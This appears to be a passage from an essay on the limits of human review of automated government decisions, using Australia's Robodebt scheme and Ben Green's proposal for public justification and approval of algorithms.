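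Officials could see from a parent's file how small the missing sum was, but they demanded the full amount because they believed the law left them no choice. Judges on the country's highest general administrative court could see it too and, unlike the officials, had the authority to interpret the law less harshly, but they upheld the rule until October 2019. More human review would have done little to help these parents as long as the reviewers accepted the rule.

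### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined a bad rule with an attempt to remove officials from the process. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

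Averaging is especially unfair to people like the farm worker. If he earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and correctly claims benefits for the other half, averaging makes it look as though he earned $500 every fortnight. He seems to have claimed too much while he was out of work, so the department sends him a debt. Its staff had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those officials worked out by hand.

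Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove them. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

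The few officers who still dealt with recipients could see some of the errors but had little power to correct them. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include a whistle-blower's claim that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the whistle-blower's claims but introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns.

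AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says the report's key message is that "there should have been a human in the loop". That is true if the human is the older kind of officer, who looked for evidence of what someone had earned each fortnight, but a human applying the new rule probably would not have helped much. A 2015 pilot used officials instead of the online system but still averaged incomes when people did not respond. If the full scheme had repeated the pilot's results, 60% of the cases would have ended in debts that were probably wrong.

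The online system worked so badly that the department later brought in large numbers of temporary staff, mostly to answer enquiries. Even then, it used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017 to 2020.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could see that averaging did not prove a debt, and several cancelled debts for that reason. But they could decide only the case in front of them. The department recalculated the debts of people who won, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. Nobody published these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to nil in the hope of ending the case before the court could rule on averaging, the method behind thousands of other decisions.

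In a second challenge that year, by Deanna Amato, the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. So a single case can end a whole system, but only if the reviewer has authority over the rule and the public can read the decision. The tribunal's members had no such authority, and the public could not read their decisions. A caseworker has less power than they had.

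### False security and misplaced blame

Green argues that governments should stop relying on reviewers as their main safeguard. His first reason is that people oversee algorithms poorly, and much of the evidence on reviewers supports this. He found that none of the 41 policies he examined required agencies to test, before using an algorithm, whether their staff could oversee it. He also borrows the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that organisations automate a task because the system outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when the system is wrong, which is harder than doing the task. This is less of a problem where staff have information that the system lacks, as the child-protection workers did.

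His second reason is that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the output a mere "second opinion" for a caseworker to review. Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consider risk scores but not base sentences on them. If the scores change no sentences, he argues, courts have no reason to use them. If they do change some, the court should have asked whether they were good enough to influence sentencing. He concludes that if an agency trusts an algorithm only with frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

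Oversight also shifts blame from leaders to staff, who become a moral crumple zone. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the detective partly responsible, but the chief and the vendors more so, because they chose to use a system known to work poorly on Black faces in a mostly Black city.

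Some systems, such as one built for mass surveillance, would be unjust even if they made no mistakes, so perfect reviewers would not make them acceptable. Green adds that better oversight would make these systems harder to oppose. That is a reason not to treat oversight as a defence of surveillance, but it does not justify poor review in a benefits agency, whose aim of paying eligible people is legitimate. Claimants there are better off if a caseworker catches more wrongful refusals, even if the director's critics are left with one less argument.

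### Justification and public approval

Green proposes a two-stage process in place of a general requirement for human oversight. In the first stage, an agency must explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. He would forbid some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must show how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm must be rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code, data and development. The more harm a mistake could do, the stricter the tests must be. The table shows who should decide in each situation.

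| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm deserves little trust | Mainly or only people, with help from the algorithm if research shows that it improves their decisions | Only people |
| Algorithm deserves trust | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with help from the algorithm if research shows that it improves their decisions |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must first show that they work well together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and harmless, and then testing the staff who will use the system. After adopting the system, the agency should keep checking how well this works, for example by looking for racial differences in overrides. Until it has such evidence, the agency should assume that oversight will not work.

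In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether it may go ahead. Green takes one model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments may use surveillance technology only after the council has discussed their report at a public meeting and approved the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, under which an agency must publish a draft, accept comments and explain how it has responded to them.

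The farm worker might have benefited from this process without taking part in it. To show that its software was trustworthy, the agency would have had to measure the software's errors, and a test that included enough seasonal workers would have revealed the problem with their earnings. If the agency had left out that test, a union or advice centre could have pointed out the omission.

Adams-Prassl proposes involving people before, after and above the loop, whether or not anyone is also in it. At the benefits agency, seasonal workers and caseworkers could help design the rules before the software applied them. After a refusal, the claimant could contest it, and an official could check other files for similar errors. Above the loop, legislators and auditors could change the threshold or withdraw the system. This gives the people affected by decisions a larger role than Green's proposal does,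 because Adams-Prassl wants them to be able to shape automated decisions in advance and contest them afterwards.

### Can institutions do better than reviewers?

Several institutions examined Robodebt and failed to stop it, which is a reason not to trust institutions too much. Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of a proposal that did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked whether the scheme was lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the findings, officials at first withheld legal advice that the scheme was unlawful, then gave him a dishonest explanation of that advice. He reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics. Institutional approval gave the scheme the same false security that Green fears from a caseworker's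 signature.

Some of this went beyond carelessness. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), concluded that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them had intentionally misled officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

Green could answer that his process would have made such deception harder. The department would have had to publish evidence that averaging worked, when its own analysis showed that it usually did not. Critics could have challenged the method before anyone received a debt, instead of having to work it out afterwards from the debt letters. But under his proposal the agency itself would write the report on which everyone else relies, and Robodebt's officials misled Cabinet by writing the account on which it relied.

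The approving body therefore needs information that the agency does not control. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the government make rules and algorithms available to independent experts and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. It also recommends that department heads be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that agencies consult frontline staff and welfare groups when designing new programmes. These groups may know about a problem before any audit finds it. But if an agency can ignore what they say, consulting them becomes another nominal review.

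A well-informed public can also approve something unjust. Most voters do not claim benefits, and some may be content with harsh rules for those who do. The royal commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, and it blamed politicians of both sides for encouraging hostility to people on welfare. Green's ban on certain uses offers some protection, since a majority could not approve them, but somebody has to decide which uses to ban. Courts and constitutional rights would still have to protect a minority that loses the vote.

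Green wants evidence that human oversight works before an agency may rely on it, but he offers little evidence that council meetings or public comments produce better algorithms. He also admits that securing real participation remains an open problem. By his own standard, governments should test the process he proposes too, for instance by comparing the error rates of systems that went through it with those of systems that did not.

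### The person refused today

Approving a good system does not help someone whom it wrongly refuses. A council that accepts an error rate of 8% does not know whose claims the software will get wrong. The fact that his elected representatives accepted this rate would not help the farm worker pay his rent or justify the agency in keeping his money.

Green criticises review on request because it is slow and leaves the person to ask for it. These are reasons to make review faster and easier, not to abolish it. His proposal would let an agency keep review if it presented evidence that its appeals correct mistakes. But he says little about what an agency owes people when the best available review is still unreliable.

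An appeal can also improve the system if the person who hears it can have the rule re-examined. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommends publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. A stronger version would require the agency either to stop using a rule that a tribunal had found unlawful or to appeal the decision. A department could then no longer give in to the few people who complained while still applying the rule to everyone else.

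### What moves from the case to the system

Another objection is that institutional oversight does not give people a decision by someone who sees them. Green partly answers this. He accepts Binns's argument that individual justice sometimes requires human judgment, and he would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people. A judge who decides a sentence without a score may pay closer attention to the defendant than one who has to justify departing from it. But if the law defines who is eligible for a benefit and the software is good, his table allows the agency to refuse a claim without anyone considering it.

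Whether the claimant then loses anything of intrinsic value depends on what made a human decision valuable. If it was self-government, control of the system may provide this better than control of single cases. The farm worker has no vote on how a caseworker treats his file, but he could vote for representatives who decide how the agency treats seasonal earnings. A version of the equal-results test can isolate this value. Two agencies use the same software, employ no caseworkers and make identical decisions. In one, elected representatives debated and approved the rules, while in the other a director chose them alone. If the second agency still lacks something of value, it must come from control of the system, because no person decides single cases in either agency.

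This value is constitutive if making the rules together is part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves. But representatives would have to settle details such as which errors are worse, not just vote to "use AI responsibly". Organisational self-control also belongs at this level, where a public agency that designs a sentencing program can satisfy Taylor's principle of meaningful public control.

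People who control the whole system can take on only part of the answerability for single decisions. Legislators and directors can answer to everyone affected for the rules, but only someone who has studied the farm worker's file, perhaps on appeal, can answer to him for the refusal.

If recognition respect includes considering what a decision will mean for the particular person, control of the whole system cannot provide it. Legislators, like the software's designers, do not know that the farm worker exists, or that he will lose his room if the payment stops. If he has a claim to have someone consider that, a public vote cannot satisfy it, even if he voted with the winning side. The agency would still owe him the attention of a person who knew what the refusal would do to him and had the power to change the decision.
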